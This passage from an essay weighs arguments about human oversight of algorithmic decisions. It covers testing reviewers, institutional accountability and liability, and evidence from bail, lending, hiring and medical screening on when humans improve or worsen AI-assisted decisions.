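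The expense is easier to defend for the limited class of systems Walter has in mind. Laux and Ruschemeier report the Commission's estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A provider could run the main test once for all its customers, leaving each bank to check only what it does differently. *How to Test* also suggests saving money by starting with a checklist and running experiments only where the answers are unclear. This would work for stop buttons and training records, but less well for the officer's judgement, because, as the same paper warns, without concrete standards a company can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

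Testing can also save money. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for evaluating a particular combination of people and AI under a given oversight policy. The method measures how reliable the combination is, how much oversight it requires and what it costs to run. A bank with these figures could discover that the officers it pays are making its decisions worse. The objection still largely applies to a firm that hires five people a year, because it has too few decisions of its own to learn from and must rely on tests the provider ran elsewhere.

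### From the laboratory to the workplace

Results from one setting may not hold in another. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on oversight as either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Walter's own experiment took place online. A participant who spends an hour judging made-up cases has no backlog and no manager asking why she is slow, and she may try harder because she knows researchers are watching.

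The obvious reply is to test people at work, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is possible even in a court. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge would see an algorithm's recommendation. They analysed three outcomes separately: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. For each outcome, they counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone on a signature who then did it, or required bail from someone who would not have done it if released on a signature.

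The interim results cover 1,891 cases. Seeing the algorithm's recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The algorithm alone would have required needless bail considerably more often than the judge did, with or without its advice. On that measure, the judge's oversight passes Walter's simple test, because the judge with the algorithm did better than the algorithm alone. But only the third comparison, with people deciding unaided, shows that the judge did about as well without the algorithm. The court therefore cannot cite the oversight's success as a reason to use the algorithm.

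Results from one county's judge don't predict how loan officers at a bank in Frankfurt will perform, but the trial shows that an institution can test its own staff without letting a machine decide any real case alone.

### When nobody can say what the right answer was

Walter's comparison requires someone to count wrong decisions. Sometimes a right answer exists but nobody can observe it, as with the bank's refused applicants. The Wisconsin court has the same problem because it never learns how a person who had to post bail would have behaved if released on a signature.

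The design of Ben-Michael and colleagues avoids much of this problem. If the bank hides the recommendation in a random half of its files, each half will contain about the same number of people who would repay. Suppose each half has 1,000 applicants, and the officers lend to 620 people who repay when they see the recommendation and 600 when they do not. They must have wrongly refused about 20 fewer people with the recommendation than without it, though the bank still doesn't know how many they wrongly refused in total. The bank can calculate only a range for how well the system would do alone, because nobody knows whether the applicants it would have accepted but the officers refused would have repaid. The range tends to be narrower when the officers and the system agree more often.

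This method does not help where people disagree about what counts as right, as they do about fairness. A tester can still check whether the hiring manager notices a garbled transcript, and can measure how much the system influences her without deciding who deserved the interview. In Wisconsin, the judge agreed with the algorithm about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation. That alone is not a fault, since good advice should influence people. But if the tester gives managers identical interviews with random scores, and their decisions follow the scores, they are not judging independently.

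A manager could pass that test and still be unfair, so for judgements of this kind, a test can expose bad oversight more easily than it can prove that oversight is good. Anyone who strictly applies Walter's rule must either stop counting the manager's sense of fairness as a safeguard or choose a definition of fairness to test it against, and defend that choice to people who prefer another.

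## The view that institutions should answer for AI, not individual reviewers

Green thinks the institution that wants to use an AI system should make such choices and answer for them, and that it should make its case to the public before the system affects anyone. He wrote about public agencies but notes that much of his analysis also applies to companies.

He argues that people mostly cannot do what human oversight laws ask of them, and that the promise of oversight lets officials adopt bad systems and leave front-line staff to take the blame. The second objection sets him apart from Walter, because it would still hold even if every reviewer passed a test.

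### What 41 policies ask of people

Of the 41 documents in Green's survey, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned American risk-scoring tools. Courts use some of these to assess defendants, and Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses another to help decide which families to investigate for child neglect or abuse. Green sorted the documents by how much they demand of the human overseer.

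Twenty laws and bills restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. The GDPR is the best-known example, and countries from Argentina to Kenya have passed or proposed similar rules. Brazil and Uganda allow such decisions but protect the people affected. Twelve of these laws and bills let someone ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

Fourteen documents stress the official's discretion. In Canada, for example, a person must make the final decision when a federal agency uses AI in a high-impact matter. Seven go further and call for "meaningful" human input, as Washington State does when its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must understand how the system works, be free to disagree with it and weigh all the relevant information herself.

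Green expects little protection from any of these rules. A restriction on solely automated decisions does not cover most of the public systems that people protest about, since an official usually makes the final decision there. Most such laws, read literally, also let an agency escape the restriction by having someone click "approve". The right to a later review helps only people who know about it and can pursue it, and the review comes after the decision has harmed them.

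Some laws rely on human discretion, but the evidence shows that people often make decisions worse when they overrule algorithms. American judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score, so introducing the scores widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

He argues that requiring "meaningful" review works no better. Reviewers in most high-stakes settings can already disagree with the system. In some studies, the explanations that policymakers hope will help reviewers understand a system made people trust its advice more, even when it was wrong. In another, people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its mistakes. Reviewers also find it hard to weigh the system's advice against other factors. Judges, law students and members of the public who made simulated bail or sentencing decisions gave more weight to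 a defendant's risk after seeing a risk score.

Green accepts that better design and training might improve on this, and he says how much is an open question. His second charge does not depend on the answer.

### How the promise of review protects a bad system

Officials can keep using an algorithm they doubt by promising that someone will override its mistakes. Green thinks that if a system needs a great many overrides or ignores something essential to the decision, the agency should instead improve the system itself, or stop using it if it cannot be improved enough.

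His main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of the concerns people had raised about the tool. A score could inform certain aspects of a sentence but not determine them. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless" of the score.

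Green argues that the court contradicted itself. It praised risk scores for helping judges decide better, which they can do only by changing some sentences, yet it found the use of COMPAS acceptable because the score had not changed the sentence. If a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to a judge. The list of concerns has a similar flaw. It leaves the judge with a tool that the court has called both reliable and possibly full of errors, and with no way to tell which description applies in a given defendant's case.

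A defender of the court could answer that a score can influence a sentence without determining it, for instance by swaying a judge torn between probation and a short prison term. The remark about Loomis's sentence may mean only that the score did him no harm, so scores could still matter in other cases. This reading removes the contradiction, but it depends on judges giving the score the right weight. The experiments on simulated sentencing make that doubtful, especially as people often do not notice how an algorithm has changed their thinking.

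Agencies can also change how they describe a system to suit the occasion. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers receive. The service has praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the result a mere "second opinion" that a person must review. An agency that does this can take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame its caseworkers for the failures.

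Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, take up this argument and compare humanwashing to greenwashing. They point to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. That exclusion would have given companies a reason to announce a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person did. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

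Green's examples show that officials use the promise of review to defend their systems, but not how many of those systems they would have given up without it. An agency under pressure to save money might have bought the software anyway and defended it some other way. His charge is therefore better supported as an account of how agencies justify algorithms than of why they adopt them.

### Blaming the person nearest to the failure

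Police in Detroit arrested a Black man solely because a facial recognition system had picked him out. The match was clearly wrong, and this was the first known arrest of its kind in the United States. Green reports that representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the officers for investigating improperly. The police chief told the television programme *60 Minutes* that facial recognition had not failed: "What failed was a horrible investigation." By then the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline.

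Green agrees that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but the department's leaders, not the officers, had chosen the system. They chose it even though such systems were known to be less accurate on Black faces, Detroit had the largest share of Black residents of any American city, and many people there opposed it. The chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

That figure can also count against the detective. If a tool is nearly always wrong, a competent investigator should treat a match as a weak lead and look for other evidence. But the people who gave detectives such a tool could have foreseen that one of them would eventually trust it. Green concludes that no form of review could have made the system acceptable, and he wants to ban police use of facial recognition.

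Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which Green cites, compares a person in the detective's position to the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the person nearest to the failure can take the blame despite having controlled little of what went wrong, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen even when that person made a mistake, as the detective did. The mistake made it easier for everyone else to focus only on the detective.

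### Liability for a failed review

Suppose the applicant whom the bank turned down because of another customer's missed payments wants compensation. The loan officer could have read the file more carefully, but the bank set her caseload and the software company built the system that made the mistake. If the officer alone bears the consequences, neither company has much reason to fix its part of the problem. Elish's idea therefore suggests that liability should fall mainly on those who can change the conditions that led to the mistake.

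In many countries employers already pay for mistakes their staff make at work, so the officer may never have to pay anything herself. She can still lose her job or her reputation, as front-line staff often do. Under Green's approach she could still be held responsible, depending on whether the system was suitable for the task and whether anyone could reasonably have expected her to oversee it. An officer who had an hour for each file and never opened one would bear much more responsibility than one who had an afternoon for two hundred files.

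With the AI Liability Directive gone, the EU relies more on its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the directive gives claimants rights to evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, unless the defendant proves otherwise. One such presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules help people who sue over a faulty product, but they are less useful to someone who complains that a bank organised its reviews badly.

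Companies can also settle liability between themselves by contract. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* analyses a provider that sells AI-produced work with a human expert as the fallback. The client cannot tell from the work whether the expert can still catch mistakes, so the provider promises to pay if something goes wrong. A provider with a capable expert can afford to promise more.

For the client to break even on average, the provider must promise a payment of at least the client's loss divided by the chance of proving the failure. If a failure costs the client €10,000 and it can prove only half of all failures, the provider must promise €20,000 per proven failure. But some courts will not enforce a payment above the actual loss, and in this example the client would then recover only half its losses on average. The paper's author knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human expertise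 as a reason to allow more. Even a generous contract would not pay the refused applicant, who is not a party to it.

### Justifying a system before using it

Green's own remedy is institutional oversight, which, unlike liability, comes before the harm. It has two stages. First, the agency writes a report justifying the algorithm and any human review that goes with it. Then the public, or a body that answers to the public, decides whether the agency may go ahead.

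The report starts with whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green wants red lines around some uses, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, that no amount of accuracy could make acceptable. For everything else, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm deserves trust. A decision needs discretion when an official has to weigh conflicting goals in circumstances that nobody could classify in advance. An algorithm deserves trust when rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair at the task in question and when outsiders can inspect its code and training data. The higher the stakes, the stricter the tests should be. Green combines the two considerations in a table:

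| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

An office that checks parking permits against fixed rules might belong in the bottom left box, where Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. Sentencing belongs on the right, because a judge has to balance the risk of reoffending against many other considerations. The table shows why he rejects both full automation and a general ban. He would let a well-tested algorithm decide some matters more or less alone, keep algorithms out of others entirely, and leave the rest to people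 unless research supports using both.

Many decisions will be hard to place. Lending looks like a matter of prediction, but it can also depend on facts the system lacks, such as whether a gap in an applicant's income was due to parental leave. Green's advice to improve or abandon a system that leaves out something essential is too strict for such cases, because no developer can anticipate every fact of this kind. The bottom right box is less strict, since a good but incomplete algorithm can still inform a person who knows the rest.

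Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with an algorithm must show that the combination improves decisions. He suggests starting with cheap online experiments on members of the public, then testing the staff who would use the system, and continuing to monitor them after it goes live. For instance, the agency could track overrides to check for racial disparities. None of the policies he surveyed required testing people and the algorithm together before use.

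So far this resembles Walter's proposal, but Green thinks a reviewer could pass every test and still not answer the main objection. Some residents do not want the police to scan their faces at all. A detective who caught every false match would not satisfy them, and the police could cite the detective's record whenever those residents complained.

For the second stage, Green borrows from existing procedures. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology. They must report how they would use and govern it and what effects it would have, and the council discusses the report in an open meeting before deciding. State and federal agencies could follow the procedure for making American regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them.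 Courts often check whether the agency did respond.

### Accountability in finance

Some bank regulators have begun to doubt that a person can check every decision made by a bank's software. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, considered it more important to retain overall accountability.

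In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) discussed AI agents that trade or make payments by themselves. She said that relying on a human in the loop for everything they do "is unlikely to be realistic", and that better frameworks for governance and accountability may be needed. She named questions such a framework would have to settle, including who is liable when an agent makes a mistaken or fraudulent payment.

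Several participants had already told the Bank much the same at three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. They wanted to put more effort into testing and monitoring whole systems and limiting what they can do (Bank of England, 2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar debate among members from finance, technology companies and universities. One member thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's components in real time. These are the members' own views, and the firms among them pay the reviewers' wages, so they have a financial reason to prefer other safeguards.

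The Financial Stability Board's consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), sets out what accountability could involve. Under the draft, a bank's board decides which uses of AI to prohibit and holds senior managers to account for the rest. The bank records who is responsible at each stage of a system's life and assigns monitoring to staff who did not build the system. Machines may do most of this monitoring, but "financial institutions and individuals retain ultimate accountability".

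The same draft still gives individual reviewers a role. It suggests that a person might approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, as with health insurance claims, and that banks should look into reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends. The final version in October went further. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), it calls for more intensive human oversight of riskier uses and clear rules on when an agent must seek a person's approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like humans.

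Financial regulators are therefore keeping individual review and adding accountability to it. Their guidance is not binding. A bank that follows it can start using a system without asking the public, which an agency could not do under Green's proposal.

### Whether public approval would be any better

A city councillor with a long technical report on an AI system and a vote that evening is in much the same position as a loan officer with two hundred files, and she may approve the system without understanding it. The agency that wrote the report also wants the system, so it has an incentive to present the evidence favourably. Green concedes that getting the public properly involved "remains an open challenge".

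The councillor does have some advantages over the loan officer. She votes once on each system rather than on each case, so the council can take weeks to decide and call its own experts. The report also stays on the record, where a journalist or lawyer can later compare its promises with what happened. These advantages make serious scrutiny more likely but don't guarantee it.

A careful vote can still harm a minority, because the people a system burdens most may be too few to stop it. Bans on certain uses would protect them, but elected bodies also have to agree to those. Before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, 62 civil society organisations asked it to prohibit several uses, including predictive policing. The proposal allowed most of these uses, classing them as high-risk.

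### Someone still has to open the file

If a benefits algorithm mixes up two claimants months after a council approved it, only someone who looks at the case can notice, and institutions can act only through such people. Green can accept this because he keeps reviewers wherever evidence supports them. He is less clear about how an accountable institution will treat them. An agency that has to answer for its mistakes might hire more reviewers and give them more time. It might also punish any caseworker whose override turns out badly, which would recreate the moral crumple zone inside the agency. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to make the institution liable and also limit what it may blame on its staff.

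Some reviewers also do the job well. Allegheny County defended its child welfare tool by saying it had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their own discretion. Green treats statements like this as false comfort. But the research by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which both Walter and Green cite, was about this county's staff, so in this case the reassurance had some basis.

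His proposal can accommodate such evidence, because he presumes that oversight fails unless an agency shows otherwise. But researchers learned what Allegheny's staff could do by studying a tool already in use, and a county that had to prove its case beforehand would have had only laboratory results to offer. A council could get around this by approving a short trial on a limited number of cases, with a set date for switching the tool off unless the council votes to keep it.

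## The view that review should be dropped where the machine decides better alone

Green would let a well-tested algorithm decide some matters more or less alone. One can generalize this into a rule that lawmakers should not require a person to review decisions that a system makes better without her. If a bank's loan officer adds more mistakes than she corrects, and every mistake does the same harm, lawmakers who require her review harm the applicants they meant to protect.

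The argument depends on measuring how well people decide alone, how well the machine decides alone, and how well they decide together. A machine that decides better than the officer might still do better with her help, because she has information it lacks. Even if the officer decides better with the machine than without it, the machine might do better still by itself. The argument also assumes that only results matter, which people who think applicants are owed a human judgement would deny.

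### When a machine is good enough to leave alone

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) draw on Bainbridge to reach a version of this view. Their "control problem" is the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to become complacent, rely on it too much or lose the confidence to challenge it. Bainbridge had described people's limited capacity to check the machine, their drifting attention and their fading skills. Zerilli and colleagues add that people come to trust the machine too much, a difficulty she barely discussed.

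Zerilli and colleagues explain complacency by trust, arguing that people neglect a machine only once they believe they can safely leave it alone. They cite as evidence that people watch an unreliable machine more closely. They are responding to Parasuraman and Manzey, who had explained complacency mainly by tasks that compete for attention.

On this account, the worst system to supervise is one that is right most of the time, because overseers stay alert when a system fails often and are hardly needed when it almost never fails. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that training or warnings can solve this problem, so they look for ways around it. For high-stakes decisions, they would generally not let a machine replace a person until it is very reliable. Until then, an institution can split up the decision and automate only the parts that a machine does almost perfectly. People should not interfere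 with those parts, and perhaps should not even see the machine's output. Zerilli and colleagues also allow, with great caution, the use of a tool so obviously imperfect that nobody will trust it blindly.

Their example of a good division of labour is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for injuries regardless of who was at fault. It handles about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018 the corporation was planning to use software to approve simple claims without anyone looking at them. The software checks that a claim is complete, works out what kind of accident it describes, and uses 12 million earlier claims to estimate how likely staff would be to accept it. The software cannot decline a claim, and any claim it does not approve goes to a member of staff.

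Zerilli and colleagues are less clear about where the threshold lies, because they use "near perfect" and "better-than-human" almost interchangeably. They mention software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, compared with 60% for a group of legal experts. The software did better than the experts but was still wrong a quarter of the time. Neither label is enough to decide whether to keep a reviewer, because one who can spot some of the software's errors without overturning many correct predictions is worth having, however badly she would do by herself.

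### People, machines and both together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had made all three measurements and were published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks as different as reading scans and spotting fake reviews, they used Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.5 a medium one.

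People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The second result is an average, and it varied sharply with which of the two was better. The combination beat both, by 0.46, where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

One team's experiments show both patterns. The two tasks used the same screen design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, a lawmaker who requires review because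 the machine is better than people is requiring it where reviewers are weakest and help least.

The kind of task mattered too. The combination lost 0.27 when people chose between fixed options, as a loan officer does, and gained 0.19 when they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues had too few open-ended results to rule out that the true gain was zero. Showing people an explanation, or how confident the AI was, made no significant difference.

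Most of these experiments used simple classifiers that predate today's leading models, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. The loss may already have been fading, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect in either direction.

In October 2026 the same team published a successor that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination still fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Leaving out the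 outlying experiments shrinks the loss to 0.20. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, which fits what Zerilli and colleagues recommend, although the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

Some of these results do not concern oversight. Someone who drafts a report with a chatbot is using a tool, and her experience is weak evidence about an officer who approves refusals. "The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because the researchers could pick the winner after seeing the scores, whereas a bank has to choose beforehand. The results still undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good system will improve it. A bank that believes its officer improves the system should have to measure whether that is true.

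### Doctors and diagnosis

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who used it gained little of its advantage.

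A different procedure helped doctors in *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians. The doctor and the AI each assessed a case independently, and the AI then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors were right 85% of the time when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it came second, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the assisted doctors. But the trial gives no evidence that the doctors improved on the AI's accuracy.

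Much of the literature compares doctors who use AI only with doctors who don't, so it cannot show whether the AI would decide better alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with AI help named the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% without it. That is a reason to give doctors the tool, but it doesn't show whether their review improves the tool's own diagnoses. The pooled evidence on language models is also thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. They could pool just two on diagnostic accuracy, and the margin of error was wide enough to include both great benefit and great harm from the AI. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, doctors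 with AI did not always beat it.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them by one standard measure, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave its output less weight than it deserved, which is the opposite of automation bias.

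AI does not outperform doctors at every task. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* concludes that AI alone is generally comparable to expert readers of fractures and not consistently better. For some brain abnormalities in unborn babies, *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* reports about 97% accuracy for both the AI and senior doctors, and 98.1% for the two combined. The test used only 100 cases, so the lead is about one case. The combined result came from a formula that gave equal weight to the AI's estimate and the doctor's confidence, not from doctors reviewing the AI's answer. It can therefore be worth including a doctor's judgement even where it is not worth letting her overrule the AI.

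### Letting the machine clear the easy cases

Rajpurkar proposed that AI should read the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they are unsure. Hospitals are testing a version of this in breast screening, where European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram.

In a Spanish study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, no radiologist read the scans that the AI rated as low risk. According to the abstract, which the French Institut national du cancer reproduces, this cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, and the programme found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 6.3. It also called back 14.8% more women for further tests, and the researchers could not show that the increase stayed within their preset limit. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*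 that the share of recalled women who had cancer held steady.

The extra cancers must have come from the scans that people still read, since an unread scan cannot lead to a diagnosis. So the study supports dropping review only for the easy majority of scans and keeping it for the rest. Any cancer in the unread scans would be found only later, when a woman noticed a lump or came back for her next screening.

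MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, followed participants for long enough to look for such cases, but it removed less of the review. Low-risk scans went to one radiologist instead of two, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that the programme found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. It also reports that 12% fewer women developed cancer between screenings, though that difference is small enough to be chance. There is therefore better evidence for reducing human review than for removing it entirely.

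Chest X-rays are another candidate for dropping human review. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* finds that AI systems could clear 42.3% of images on average without a person and caught 97.8% of the abnormal ones. Radiologists in other research caught between 53.6% and 95.5%, though they read different images. How much a hospital can safely hand over depends on its cut-off for clearing an image. In the mammography studies that *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* compares, the share of scans the AI cleared alone ranged from 20% to 70%.

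### Better at what?

Everyone agrees that a radiologist should find cancers, but judges have several aims when they sentence someone, and a machine may serve only one of them.

One simulation suggested that an algorithm choosing whom to hold before trial could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies and sex offences, and left the final decision to judges. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined the effects by comparing defendants who could receive a score with those who could not, before and after the change.

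Judges did pay attention to the scores. The guidelines recommended an alternative to prison for nonviolent offenders who scored below the cut-off, and those just below it got sentences about 23% shorter than those just above it. But judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of the people who qualified. Using the scores did not change the overall rate of imprisonment for nonviolent offenders, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

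The judges departed from the tool's recommendations in a pattern. They were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool scores as risky because young people reoffend more. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider the young less to blame, so these departures need not mean, as a critic of human review could argue, that judges spoiled a good tool. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration relative to older defendants by 4 percentage points, compared with 15 in a simulation where judges followed every recommendation. In the final version of the article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict obedience would have put fewer people behind bars overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

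Many of the judges' decisions that look like mistakes when measured by predicted reoffending were deliberate, because the judges had other aims. Other departures from the scores are harder to defend. In the courts where the scores had most influence, racial gaps grew, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American courts, describes judges who cited the scores selectively to justify harsher treatment before trial. Taking the decision away from judges would remove their mercy as well as their bias, so anyone who proposes it has to say which aims the machine should serve.

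Fairness can also be a reason to keep the human reviewer. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first offered recruiters a list of 100 candidates, which they may use or skip. For 58,765 vacancies, Kaya and Bogers calculated the ratio of women's chance of being contacted to men's, where 1 means equal chances.

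| How Jobindex chose whom to contact | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiters searching without the list | 0.813 |
| The software's top candidates, if contacted automatically | 0.699 |
| Recruiters using the list and then searching | 0.854 |

When recruiters picked from the list, the ratio for those picks was 0.791, so their review undid part of the software's imbalance. The ratio reached 0.876 when they later searched for candidates themselves. The recruiters did not see candidates' names, photos or gender. They chose which vacancies to use the list for, and those vacancies may have differed from the others, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. The ratio also doesn't measure how good the candidates were. But a company that had compared only the speed or accuracy of the two methods could have dropped the recruiters without noticing that this would disadvantage women.

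This doesn't refute the rule that review should be dropped where the machine does less harm alone, but it makes the rule harder to apply, because somebody has to decide what counts as harm before anyone can measure it. At Jobindex, applying the rule might well mean keeping the recruiters if unfairness to women counted as harm.

### What a good average can hide

Even if the bank has settled what it is measuring, and its system does better alone on every count, the test may have missed a rare disaster. If the system makes a ruinous mistake once in 10,000 cases, a trial of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing none. The officer might stop such a mistake if it were absurd enough, such as a mortgage for a customer who died last year. But she might also miss it, because people are especially bad at noticing rare failures in a system that is usually right.

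The system may also make fewer mistakes than the officers did, but those mistakes can fall almost entirely on one group of people. Officers differ in what they overlook, so an applicant refused by a careless one may be approved at another branch. If the system misreads the payslips of one large employer, it refuses that employer's staff at every branch.

A system trained on years of low interest rates may also perform badly when rates jump. The evidence that a human would adapt is weaker than one might hope. *Confirmation bias* cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did not outperform it on three difficult tasks, even in cases unlike those it was trained on. An officer who has read about the rate rise may know something that is missing from the system's data, but the bank should not count on her using that knowledge.

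A comparison made this year also tests people who learned the job before the machine arrived. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their hospitals introduced AI assistance, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4%. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, as it would be expected to if the doctors had lost skill. The study therefore suggests that relying on AI may erode skill, but does not prove it. If it does, a bank that relies on its system for ten years may find that nobody can take over when it fails. This is not a straightforward argument for review, though, because an officer who only confirms recommendations can lose the same skill.

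### Checking samples instead of every case

Defenders of dropping review can answer most of these objections without putting the officer back on every file. The bank could pick 200 files at random each month and have officers judge them without seeing what the system decided. This would cost far less than reviewing thousands, and the officers could spend an hour on each file. They would also keep practising a skill the bank might one day need.

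Sampling works well for errors that many decisions share. If the system makes the same mistake in 1% of its decisions, a sample of 200 has about an 87% chance of including at least one. If the officers recognise only half of these mistakes, the chance of finding at least one is still about 63%, and the bank draws another sample the next month. An officer who reviews files one at a time may correct three misread payslips and never realise that they came from the same employer. An auditor who looks for patterns is more likely to notice the connection, and the developer can then correct the error for everyone. The bank could sample more heavily from groups that have suffered discrimination, or after a shock such as a jump in interest rates.

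Sampling is nearly useless against rare disasters. A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a 2% chance of appearing in the month's sample of 200. The bank therefore needs limits that apply before a decision takes effect, such as a rule that sends every unusually large loan to a person. This rule still requires human review, but only where a mistake would do the most damage.

Appeals depend on the victim knowing that something went wrong. A refused applicant knows she was refused, though she may not know why or have the time to fight it. New Zealand's accident scheme avoids that difficulty because its software can approve claims but not refuse them. But when breast screening is automated, a woman whose scan the AI wrongly clears receives good news and has no reason to appeal. The hospital can learn of the mistake only by rereading a sample of cleared scans or by tracing the women who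 later fall ill.

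## The view that people are owed human judgement however well it performs

Some people think that anyone whose life a decision will shape has a claim to another person's judgement, whether or not that judgement is more accurate than a machine's. A bank that audits a good sample of its machine's decisions may find nearly every pattern of error, but most refused applicants will still have had no person consider their case. On this view, the bank wrongs those applicants even when the refusals are correct.

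Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that lawmakers may want a person to play in an automated process. She may correct errors, or take over when the system breaks down. She may give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or bear responsibility for it. She may slow the process down, connect the system to its users, or keep her job. She may also be there to show that lawmakers did something about automation. One person often fills several of these roles, and lawmakers may accept a less accurate process for the sake of one of them. The experiments on automation bias mostly measure how well people correct errors, so they don't show how much the bias matters for the other roles.

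### What survives when the reviewer stops thinking

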